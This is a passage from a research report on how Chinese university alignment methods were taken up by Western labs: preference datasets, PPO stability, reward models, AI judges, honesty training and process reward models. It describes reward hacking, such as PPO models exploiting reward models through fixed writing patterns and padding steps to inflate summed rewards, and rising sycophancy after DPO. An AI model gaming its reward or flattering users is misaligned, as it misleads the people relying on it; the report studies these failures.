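Olmo 3 still uses UltraFeedback's approach in part. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the model's DPO data as 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. In the delta pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Nearly half of Ai2's preference data therefore comes from a Chinese company's models, which is company influence rather than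 uptake of university alignment research.

The same paper reports that after DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the delta pairs alone, so dropping the judge may have increased it.

| Model | Developer | What it took from UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
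| Zephyr (2023) | Hugging Face | Original answers and GPT-4's overall scores |
| Notus (2023) | Argilla | Original answers, with pairs rebuilt from the four separate scores |
| Tülu 2 (2023) | Ai2 | Original dataset |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Ai2 | Method and about two-thirds of the prompts, with new answers and scores |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | Ai2 | Method on a larger scale, with answers from its own models |
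| SmolLM2 (2025) | Hugging Face | Original dataset |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Ai2 | GPT judging for about half of the pairs |

In 2026, researchers mainly use the original dataset as standard material for experiments. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* uses Hugging Face's version to test a new training method. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses the name for a cheaper way to generate preference data.

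### Tsinghua's design or GPT-4's preferences

There is a good case that Western labs were really adopting GPT-4's preferences. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) classifies training on UltraFeedback as distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one, rather than as learning from human feedback. In an experiment, Ivison and colleagues split the dataset by which models had written the answers and trained on 10,000 pairs from each group. The average score was 57.3 with answers from the strongest models, 58.1 with those from the middle group and 57.5 with those from the weakest. Because the quality of the answers made so little difference, they conclude that GPT-4's choices between answers mattered more.

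But GPT-4's choices alone were not enough to raise the average. AlpacaFarm, an American dataset also labeled by GPT-4, left it almost unchanged at 56.9 with 19,465 pairs. Parts of UltraFeedback of about the same size reached 57.9 with ShareGPT prompts and 58.9 with prompts from FLAN, a collection of language tasks. GPT-4 was the judge in all three cases, so the difference must come from the prompts, the range of models or the scoring method, all of which the Tsinghua team designed. This is moderate evidence, because gaps of one or two points can arise by chance between training runs.

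Scoring each quality separately seems to be one useful part of the design. The mean of the four scores beat the overall score by 0.7 points. HelpSteer, whose human annotators also rated several qualities separately, nearly matched Anthropic's HH-RLHF with about one-seventeenth as many pairs. Argilla built this scoring method into its software library as a component, also called *UltraFeedback*, which developers can run on their own prompts with a judge of their choice.

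Ai2's recipes are the clearest evidence that UltraFeedback's design was valuable apart from its data. Ai2 kept the procedure for two generations of models, and credited the source, even when it was paying for new answers and new scores. It would have had no reason to do so if only GPT-4's 2023 preferences had mattered. On the four levels of uptake, Zephyr, Tülu 2 and SmolLM2 count as reuse of data, and Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 as adoption of a method.

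UltraChat is a weaker example than UltraFeedback of Western labs adopting Chinese university research. ChatGPT generated all of its text, and Hugging Face discarded six-sevenths of the conversations before training Zephyr. By the time of SmolLM2, Hugging Face had replaced UltraChat with its own data mixture. About 10,000 of UltraChat's opening questions stayed in use longer as prompts in UltraFeedback.

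## Reward models and AI judges from Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong

Besides preference data such as UltraFeedback, developers who use PPO for RLHF need a reliable reward model, stable training and a way to judge the result. Fudan's language group worked on reward models and training stability, and Pengfei Liu's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong worked on judging. Later papers cite this work, but there is little documentation of Western labs using its methods.

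### Signs that PPO is failing

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues from Fudan and ByteDance studied why PPO so often fails on language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a standard version of PPO. The training loss stabilized and the reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers any better. The model had learned a few fixed writing patterns that the reward model scored too highly, a failure the team calls pattern collapse.

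The reward cannot reveal this problem, because the chat model has learned to exploit the reward model. Zheng and colleagues found three better warning signs: the chat model drifts far from its starting point (a rising KL divergence), its answers get longer, and its perplexity falls, meaning it becomes less uncertain about each next token.

They then tested the many small adjustments that PPO users had tried in other fields. One is to rescale each reward and cut off extreme values:

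$$\tilde{r} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar{r}}{s},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 4 and $\delta$ is 0.3, then scores of 4 and 10 both become 0.3, so the model gets no extra reward for the higher score. This made training more stable, but the warning signs kept rising slowly, so clipping probably only delays the collapse.

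A penalty on every token for drifting from the starting model worked for longer. The team gave it a weight of 0.05 and found the penalty critical, whereas Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen little effect. Starting PPO with the reward-estimating network already trained also helped. Skipping supervised fine-tuning badly damaged the model's language ability.

The team combined the most useful settings into a recipe called PPO-max, which ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. Human annotators compared the resulting English model with the supervised model it started from. On harmlessness prompts, they preferred the PPO-max model 62 percent of the time and the starting model 5 percent. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44 and 30 percent. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO-max training reduced the share of harmlessness comparisons lost to ChatGPT from 45 to 24 percent.

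These results show that RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning, but not that PPO-max gives better answers than ordinary PPO, because the comparison included no ordinary PPO model. The evidence for PPO-max itself is the training curves, and Zheng and colleagues say they were aiming for stability more than final performance.

### Ten reward models vote on the labels

The second Fudan report deals with bad labels. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time, so many labels in Anthropic's public preference dataset, HH-RLHF, are probably wrong or close to arbitrary. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for them by training ten reward models on the dataset, each in a different random order. (One of the authors' affiliations is Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance equipment.)

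Wang and colleagues define the preference strength of a pair of answers as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over ten reward models. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the chosen answer refused and the rejected one gave the address, and the preference strength was 9.16. When a user wanted a running routine, the two answers were nearly identical questions about what kind, and the strength was 0.0027.

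About a quarter of the training pairs had a strength below zero. The models had trained on these labels and still scored the rejected answer higher, which suggests the labels conflict with the rest of the data. To check this, the team had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6 percent of the original labels in the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4 percent where the strength was near zero, and 16.4 percent in the 500 pairs with the lowest.

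The team also trained reward models on one tenth of the data at a time. The two tenths with the lowest preference strength produced models that did worse than guessing, and the next two produced models that did no better than guessing. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the lowest fifth made that data useful. Wang and colleagues also softened doubtful labels and added a margin, which requires a bigger score gap when the preference is strong. They credit this idea to Meta's Llama 2. Their formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, which is probably a misprint because the margin would have no effect on training there.

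In PPO runs without the drift penalty, the chat model's drift grew slowly and steadily when the reward model was trained on corrected labels, while it rose sharply with uncorrected labels. GPT-4 Turbo judged the chat models from the corrected-label runs much more harmless but only slightly more helpful.

Voting cannot catch a mistake that most annotators make, though, because all ten models learn from the same annotators. It may also treat a genuine minority preference as an error and reverse it.

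The report's other main method, MetaRM, addresses the problem that a reward model gets worse at telling answers apart as the chat model changes. It trains the reward model to spread out its scores on new, unlabelled answers while still learning from the old labels. Human judges preferred its results to those of ordinary PPO by 58 percent to 18 on harmlessness and 67 to 5 on helpfulness. These figures are somewhat favourable to MetaRM, because the team used the best of several training rounds for each task and win rates fell in the next round.

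### A judge that writes its reasons first

In 2023 researchers often used GPT-4 to judge chat models, but it was expensive and OpenAI could change it at any time. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced Auto-J, an open alternative built from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Auto-J can compare two answers or rate one, and it writes a critique before giving its verdict.

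The team sorted requests into 58 scenarios, such as writing an email or planning an event, and wrote 332 criteria for judging them. GPT-4 then applied the criteria to pairs of answers from public datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF. The team threw out comparisons where GPT-4 disagreed with the human label, leaving 3,436 pairs, and added 960 critiques of single answers.

The team trained Auto-J on GPT-4's written judgments but left the criteria out of its input, because earlier versions given the criteria often just paraphrased them. They also trained it on each pair of answers in both orders, since AI judges tend to favour an answer based on its position.

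The main test had 1,392 pairs. A judge evaluated each pair in both orders and succeeded only if it matched the human label both times. With ties allowed, random guessing would succeed about 11 percent of the time. Auto-J scored 54.8 percent, behind GPT-4 (61.9) but ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model (45.9) and ChatGPT (42.7).

Writing a critique did not make Auto-J's verdicts more accurate. A version that gave only the verdict scored 55.0, and an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs scored 54.5. But critiques let people read and check the reasons for a verdict. Human judges preferred Auto-J's critiques to GPT-4's by 46.1 percent to 36.2 percent, though the critiques can still be wrong. In one example that the paper presents as a success, Auto-J faults a salmon recipe for lacking cooking times, even though it later quotes them from the recipe.

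### Training a model to say it does not know

Fudan's English reward model had a related fault. It tended to give low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information and high scores to confident but wrong answers. For example, it gave a high score to an answer that described kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, as a porridge.

In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), Yang, Chern and colleagues trained models to answer questions when they have the knowledge and to say so when they don't. The paper's senior authors are Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University and Pengfei Liu, so it counts as a Chinese-American collaboration under Concordia AI's rule.

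To find out what a model knows, the team had it answer each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times. The simplest training method treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, and trains the model to give a right answer. For every other question, it trains the model to apologize for not knowing. A second method adds a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain" to right answers, depending on how many of the ten were right. A third trains on all ten answers but replaces each wrong one with an admission of ignorance, so a question the model got right nine times yields nine right answers and one "I don't know".

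The honesty score combines two measures:

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{prudence} + (100 - \text{over-caution})\right]$$

Prudence is the percentage of questions the retrained model declines among those that neither it nor the original model answers correctly. Over-caution is the percentage it declines among those the original model answered correctly. A model that always or never declines scores 50. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on new trivia questions.

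| Version | Prudence | Over-caution | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 73.71 |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 | 64.70 |
| Known or unknown | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 71.30 |
| Confidence stated in words | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 73.34 |
| All ten answers | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 68.88 |

Training on all ten answers gave the highest honesty score but lowered accuracy by almost five points. Stating confidence in words seems like the better tradeoff, with nearly the same honesty score and almost no loss of accuracy. It also worked on 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known about. The retrained model declined 79.9 percent of these questions, while the original model declined none.

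As a control, Yang and colleagues trained the same model on correct answers to all 8,000 questions, including those it could not answer. The model then scored 87.7 percent on a set of questions it had previously answered perfectly. Teaching a model to state facts it does not know seems to encourage it to make things up.

This is a narrow kind of honesty. The method infers what a model knows from whether it answers correctly. Yang and colleagues excluded lying from the study because they thought models at the time rarely gave answers they knew were wrong unless prompted or trained to.

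### Rankings on RewardBench

Most of the results so far come from the teams that built the models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an independent test, created at Ai2. Each item has a prompt, a good answer and a worse one, often with a specific flaw such as a bug in code. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the good one scores higher, by any amount. Guessing would give 50 percent. The overall score averages results for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, plus older test sets at half weight.

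The ranking in the paper dates from about May 2024. Eurus-RM-7b, whose paper shares several authors with Tsinghua's UltraFeedback, came fourth among open models with 81.6, against 89.0 for the leader. It narrowly beat Starling-RM-34B (81.4), an American model nearly five times its size.

UltraRM-13b, the reward model from the UltraFeedback paper, scored only 54.3 on safety. It scored a refusal above dangerous content 18 percent of the time, although it was right on 94.8 percent of harmless questions that sound alarming. This fits its training data, because UltraFeedback has no scores for harm.

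None of the top 20 open models in the RewardBench ranking is listed under the names of the Peking, Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong groups. The RewardBench code can also test models on Peking's SafeRLHF data, but Lambert and colleagues left those results out of the ranking, along with results on other data that was noisy or lacked clear instructions.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25 percent of them right. A model that prefers the right answer to each wrong one 80 percent of the time would get only about half of these items right, if the three comparisons were independent. A new section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that a model does not strongly favour one of them.

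Chinese reward models had become very strong by the time of the revised 2025 ranking. A model from the Chinese company Skywork leads with 84.1, and Skywork has seven of the 21 models listed. None of the 21 appears under the name of any of the four university groups, but several appear under personal account names, so some could be university work.

A reward model with a high score does not always give good results when used for training. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works much better in RLHF when it comes from the same model family as the chat model. Fudan researchers had seen a similar problem in 2023, when a reward model whose training was stopped early was about as accurate as the fully trained one but gave poor results with PPO.

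### Citation without use

A citation can be weak evidence of uptake, as RewardBench shows. Lambert and colleagues cite the second Fudan report for the point that annotators' disagreements limit the accuracy of reward models, but they do not use the report's voting method. They also cite Auto-J as an example of prompting a chat model to judge its own answers, which is not how Auto-J works.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives PPO-max one sentence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists the second Fudan report in its references, and *HonestLLM* (2024) lists *Alignment for Honesty*. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes Auto-J accurately but trains its own judge without GPT-4's scores. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) trains retrieval-augmented models to admit uncertainty, and describes its method as building on earlier training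 methods that apparently include the one by Yang and colleagues.

*Alignment for Honesty* used Auto-J to grade the retrained models' helpfulness, but that paper and the Auto-J paper both come from Liu's group. AlphaNeural's *intent v0.1*, which copies the description of a model from the company Pulze, also cites the Auto-J paper. It names GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so the citation is not evidence that Pulze used Auto-J for judging.

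PPO-max's influence would be hard to trace even in open code. OpenAI had already used the per-token penalty, and reward clipping came from earlier reinforcement learning work, so a Western library that offers both could have taken them from the original sources.

### Judging in 2026

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still uses the older method of training a reward model that outputs one number, and calls PPO the "industry-standard" algorithm. But such models now compete with AI judges that write text. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes AI judges as important for both testing and training. Six of the 21 models in the RewardBench 2 ranking are judges that write text, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

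Researchers now often use a general-purpose model as the judge instead of training one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5 and checks a sample of its scores against another company's model. *UDHRBench* (2026) has four general models give a label and a rating, without written reasons. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, is closer to Auto-J's design because it gives GPT-5 mini separate criteria for each scenario. Even so, the judge often misclassified neutral phrases as malicious.

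Auto-J's design has therefore stayed useful longer than the model, which a cheap general model can now replace. Fudan's idea of checking labels by agreement between models is also still in use. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues labelled an answer as accurate or inaccurate only when two language models independently agreed. In both cases, the resemblance alone is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

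## Process reward models and the supervision of reasoning

An ordinary reward model gives a finished answer a single score. This is a crude signal for mathematics, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, or spoil a mostly good solution with one wrong step. A process reward model scores each step. Google DeepMind researchers openly built on a Chinese method for training these models, which is the clearest case so far of a frontier company adopting work that came partly from a Chinese university.

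### Human labels for every step

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people check GPT-4's solutions to competition mathematics problems line by line. The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mainly gave them wrong solutions that the best reward model at the time had rated highly, because labelling those would improve the model most. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

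The team then trained a process reward model to predict the labels. The model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right, so one doubtful step lowers the score sharply. A solution with five steps at 0.98 and one at 0.30 scores 0.27. The team used this score to pick one of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2 percent of the picks were correct. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process model's picks were correct 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether the final answer is correct, and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

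Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision is safer, because a model rewarded only for results may learn to exploit flaws in how developers measure them. They wrote that process supervision "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", meaning reasoning that people have read and endorsed. Safer methods often make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax, but here the safer method also solved more problems. They did not use the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they left open whether it would learn to exploit those scores instead.

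Cost was the obvious obstacle. Labellers had to pass a 30-question screening test, and the team discarded about a quarter of the more than one million labels it collected, either because they were used for quality control or because the labeller could not finish the task. Harder subjects would need more expert labellers.

### Labelling a step by what follows from it

*Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained a process reward model without human labellers. Peiyi Wang of Peking University led the work during an internship at DeepSeek, with co-authors from both institutions, Tsinghua, the University of Hong Kong and Ohio State University. The last two authors are from DeepSeek and Peking University, so the two institutions share the credit under Concordia AI's rule.

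They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they take the solution up to that step and have a second model, the completer, finish it several times. With $N$ continuations ending in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and a known correct answer $a^*$, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

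In an invented example, Ana buys four pens at $3 and two notebooks at $5 and pays with a $50 note. Her change is $28. A model writes three steps, and the completer continues eight times from each:

| Step | Continuations that reach $28 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 15. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3. The total is 12 + 15 = 27. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

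Step 2 is wrong, but one continuation redid the notebook calculation and got $28. The hard label therefore counts the step as good, a false positive, while the soft label stays low. Step 3 adds correctly but gets a zero because it builds on the earlier mistake. The labels describe the solution so far rather than the latest step alone.

More continuations make false positives more common. If the completer has a one-in-eight chance of recovering from a wrong step, the chance that at least one continuation recovers is 41 percent with four continuations, 66 percent with eight, and 88 percent with sixteen. This fits the results of Shao and colleagues, who labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels matched their hand labels 86 percent of the time with four continuations and less often with more, while soft labels kept improving. They still trained on hard labels, because these suited a standard language-model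 pipeline and the resulting scorer was about as good as one trained on soft labels.

The 86 percent figure probably overstates the quality of the training data. It comes from grade-school problems and a 70-billion-parameter completer, whereas the team built the dataset with a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight continuations, and included much harder problems. On hard problems, the opposite error, giving a good step a zero, also matters. If the completer can finish a correct partial solution only one time in ten, all eight attempts will fail 43 percent of the time.

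The scorer worked well despite the noise. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each method chose among 256 solutions. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH is the set of competition problems that OpenAI used.

| Method of choosing | Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | Llama 2 70B, MATH | DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | DeepSeek 67B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.0 | 39.4 | 88.2 | 45.4 |
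| Outcome reward model | 91.8 | 40.4 | 92.6 | 45.3 |
| Math-Shepherd | 93.2 | 44.5 | 93.3 | 47.0 |

Shao and colleagues also used the step scores as rewards in PPO, which raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 percent, compared with 31.3 percent when an outcome model supplied the rewards. After this training, choosing among the model's solutions by step score gave 41.1 percent, less than the 42.3 percent from a majority vote. The researchers suspected that the scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model, a problem that became central in later work.

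Math-Shepherd's data also produced a better scorer of MATH solutions than PRM800K did, but this does not show that automatic labels are better than human ones. Math-Shepherd's dataset was four times larger, and PRM800K's labels are for GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the Llama models in the experiment.

### Google DeepMind makes the labels cheaper

Continuing eight times from every step takes a lot of computing. Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind reduced the computation with a method called OmegaPRM, described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). They write that their work "shared the essence" of Math-Shepherd and of a similar method called MiPS.

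OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first mistake in a wrong solution, since a process reward model needs labels only up to that point. The system cuts the solution in half and runs eight continuations from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the right answer, the first mistake must be in the second half; otherwise, it is probably in the first. The system then repeats the process on that half. For a solution in 16 pieces, checking every piece would take 128 continuations, while the search takes 32.

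The method also stores each continuation in a tree, then searches some of them for mistakes. It gives priority to wrong solutions that continue from a promising point, because those contain mistakes the model should have been able to avoid. With the same amount of computing, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from the Math-Shepherd procedure.

They then trained scorers on different sets of labels and used the scores to weight a vote among 64 solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

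| Source of the step labels | Gemini Pro, MATH | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, MATH | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 92.2 |
| PRM800K | 67.6 | 92.9 | 57.2 | 91.7 |
| Math-Shepherd's published data | 67.2 | 92.7 | 57.4 | 90.5 |
| Math-Shepherd's procedure, rerun at Google | 67.2 | 91.8 | 55.2 | 91.4 |
| None (plain majority vote) | 67.2 | 92.7 | 54.7 | 90.6 |

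In the headline result, Gemini Pro's score on MATH rose from 51 to 69.4 percent. Most of that gain comes from majority voting, which reaches 67.2 percent without any scorer. OmegaPRM outperformed the published Math-Shepherd data by 2.2 points with Gemini Pro and 0.8 with Gemma 2, or 11 and 4 problems out of 500. The saving in computing is better established than the gain in accuracy.

In a small test of whether the scorer could identify correct steps, soft labels gave 70.1 percent accuracy and hard labels 63.3 percent. This conflicts with Math-Shepherd, whose Chinese team found almost no difference between the two in how well the final scorer chose solutions.

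The work by Luo and colleagues is strong evidence of uptake. They used the Chinese dataset as a baseline, reran the procedure, adopted its definition of a good step and improved the search. They also thanked Peiyi Wang for clarifying details. On the four levels, this counts as adoption of a method, but only in research, because they do not say that Google trained a released Gemini model this way.

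### Rewarding progress instead of promise

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), from Google Research, Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees with Math-Shepherd about what the label should measure. It points out that a solution's chance of success reflects both the latest step and everything before it. Suppose one partial solution's chance falls from 60 to 55 percent after a step, and another's rises from 20 to 40 percent. A Math-Shepherd-style scorer prefers the first because its chance is still higher, even though its latest step made success less likely.

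They reward the change instead, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

$$A^{\mu}(\text{step}) = Q^{\mu}(\text{after the step}) - Q^{\mu}(\text{before the step})$$

Here $Q^{\mu}$ is the chance that a model $\mu$, the prover, will finish the solution correctly. The prover has to differ from the model being trained because standard reinforcement learning already calculates the advantage under that model, so adding it again would leave the direction of training unchanged.

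A very weak prover fails whichever step it starts from, and a very strong one always succeeds, so neither helps distinguish good steps from bad. One option is to give the model $K$ attempts and count the result as a success if any attempt succeeds, which turns a chance of $Q$ into $1-(1-Q)^K$. If a step raises the model's own chance from 10 to 20 percent, the chance with four attempts rises from 34 to 59 percent, which makes the step's effect easier to see. With 32 attempts it rises from 97 to nearly 100 percent, and the difference almost disappears. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2B, four attempts also worked better than either two or 32.

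Setlur and colleagues add the progress score to the usual reward for a correct answer. When Gemma models used the combined score to search for solutions step by step, they were more than 8 points more accurate than when an outcome model chose among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning, the combined score raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards and needed about a sixth as many samples. The best prover for the 9-billion-parameter model was a 2-billion-parameter one, so the benefit did not come from imitating a stronger model.

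The paper both criticises and builds on Math-Shepherd. It cites earlier gains of only 1 to 2 percent from automatic step scores in reinforcement learning as a reason to doubt their value. Math-Shepherd's own advantage over outcome rewards was similar, between 0.8 and 2.4 points. But the team still uses the Chinese labelling procedure, which estimates each chance of success by sampling continuations, and changes only what it calculates from those estimates.

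### Step scores without step labels

A group centred on Tsinghua then asked whether step labels were necessary. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model only on whether complete solutions are right or wrong, then derive a score for each step from that model. The first author works at the University of Illinois and the corresponding authors at Tsinghua.

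The method scores a complete answer $y$ with the ratio from DPO, $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, except that $\pi$ is now the scoring model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. Training raises $r$ for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and every token has its own score:

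$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value the team used, a step scores 0.15 if the trained model assigns it 20 times the probability that the reference model does, and −0.035 if it assigns half the probability.

It is not obvious that these pieces should mean anything, since training never looks at steps. Yuan and colleagues prove that the scores up to step $t$ add up to

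$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

which is a kind of average of the final scores over all the ways the reference model might continue. The proof is short. The term $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Averaging over the reference model's continuations cancels its probabilities for the unwritten part and leaves the trained model's, which sum to one. All that remains is the ratio for the part already written.

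So the running total serves the same purpose as Math-Shepherd's continuations, but without generating any. It falls between the average final score (the soft label) and the highest (the hard label). With $\beta = 0.05$, it is close to the highest. For example, if two continuations are equally likely and have final scores of 1 and 0, the total is 0.965.

The equation holds for any two language models, however badly trained. It guarantees that the step scores fit the model's own final scores, but not that those final scores identify correct solutions. That has to come from experiments. Yuan and colleagues used 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and averaged accuracy on MATH over three solution-writing models and three numbers of candidates:

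| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit, trained with DPO | 50.4 |
| Implicit, trained on single right-or-wrong labels | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd's procedure on the same data | 47.8 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, using its own probabilities | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, original release | 45.6 |

The implicit scorer trained on single labels did slightly better than Math-Shepherd's procedure, which needed 38.8 times as much computing. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit scorer didn't improve it. The saving in computing is large, but the differences in accuracy are small, and one of the four implicit versions did worse than Math-Shepherd's procedure. The original Math-Shepherd release was no better than an untrained newer model, so a scorer's quality seems to depend largely on the underlying language model.

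### PRIME

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME; Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses step scores in reinforcement learning. The scores are easy to obtain, which makes it practical to retrain the scorer constantly. Ganqu Cui, the first author, also led the UltraFeedback paper, and most of the team is at Tsinghua.

PRIME's scorer starts as a copy of the chat model, so it needs no separate training stage. In each round, the chat model writes four answers to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the results. The team drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current model. PRIME then uses the checked answers to update the scorer, which gives every token a reward. PRIME adds these token rewards to the reward for the final result, compares each answer's total with those of the other answers to the same problem, and updates the chat model.

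The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model. PRIME needed only 40 percent as many training steps as outcome rewards alone to reach the same reward. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics and coding tests after 240 steps with each of four reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
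| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |

All four improved, though a gain of less than two points might not recur in a second run. The team trained the main PRIME model for 592 steps, reaching a score of 43.9, but stopped the outcome-only model at 240 steps, so the fair comparison is between the scores at step 240.

In a further experiment, the team trained a scorer in advance on 500,000 extra solutions and then froze it. Its accuracy was high at first but fell steadily as the chat model changed, while scorers that kept learning became more accurate. The scorer with no advance training produced the best results.

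Later papers treat implicit scoring as an established approach. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) puts implicit methods in their own category. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends them to agents that take a series of actions. It uses PRIME as a baseline and notes that PRIME works only for tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome.

### Why DeepSeek left step scores out

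The PRIME team released its models in early January 2025 and its paper in February. Between the two came DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. Cui and colleagues describe three obstacles to step scores in large-scale training:

- **Steps are hard to define and judge.** Text does not divide naturally into steps, and a wrong one can still help by ruling out a path.
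- **A fixed scorer invites reward hacking.** The chat model learns to exploit its mistakes, and updating an ordinary process reward model requires new step labels each time.
- **Training the scorer is an extra expense.** It needs its own data and its own training stage.

DeepSeek's researchers report that they reached similar conclusions and therefore did not use process reward models in R1's large-scale training. At least four people, including Peiyi Wang and Zhihong Shao, co-wrote both the Math-Shepherd and R1 papers. Their decision not to use a method they had helped invent is strong evidence against it for this purpose.

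The alternative is to have a program give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not, or, for code, a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Training then cannot exploit the errors of a learned scorer. Cui and colleagues conceded that leading models had "not yet demonstrated meaningful progress with dense rewards", meaning rewards for individual steps or tokens. The weakness of rewarding only the outcome, which OpenAI described in 2023, is that a correct answer earns the full reward however bad the reasoning was.

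PRIME addresses the second and third obstacles fairly well, because its scorer learns from outcomes the program has already checked. It avoids the first by scoring tokens instead of steps. But the evidence comes from much smaller models than R1. When the team skipped supervised fine-tuning, as DeepSeek had done in one version of R1, progress levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the answers had become less varied.

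Another response is to change how the step scores are combined. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that summing step rewards lets a model gain reward from steps that the scorer overrates. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the total is 2.0, and adding five empty steps scored at 0.9 would raise it to 6.5. A method called PURE uses the lowest score instead, which stays at 0.2 however many of these steps the model adds.

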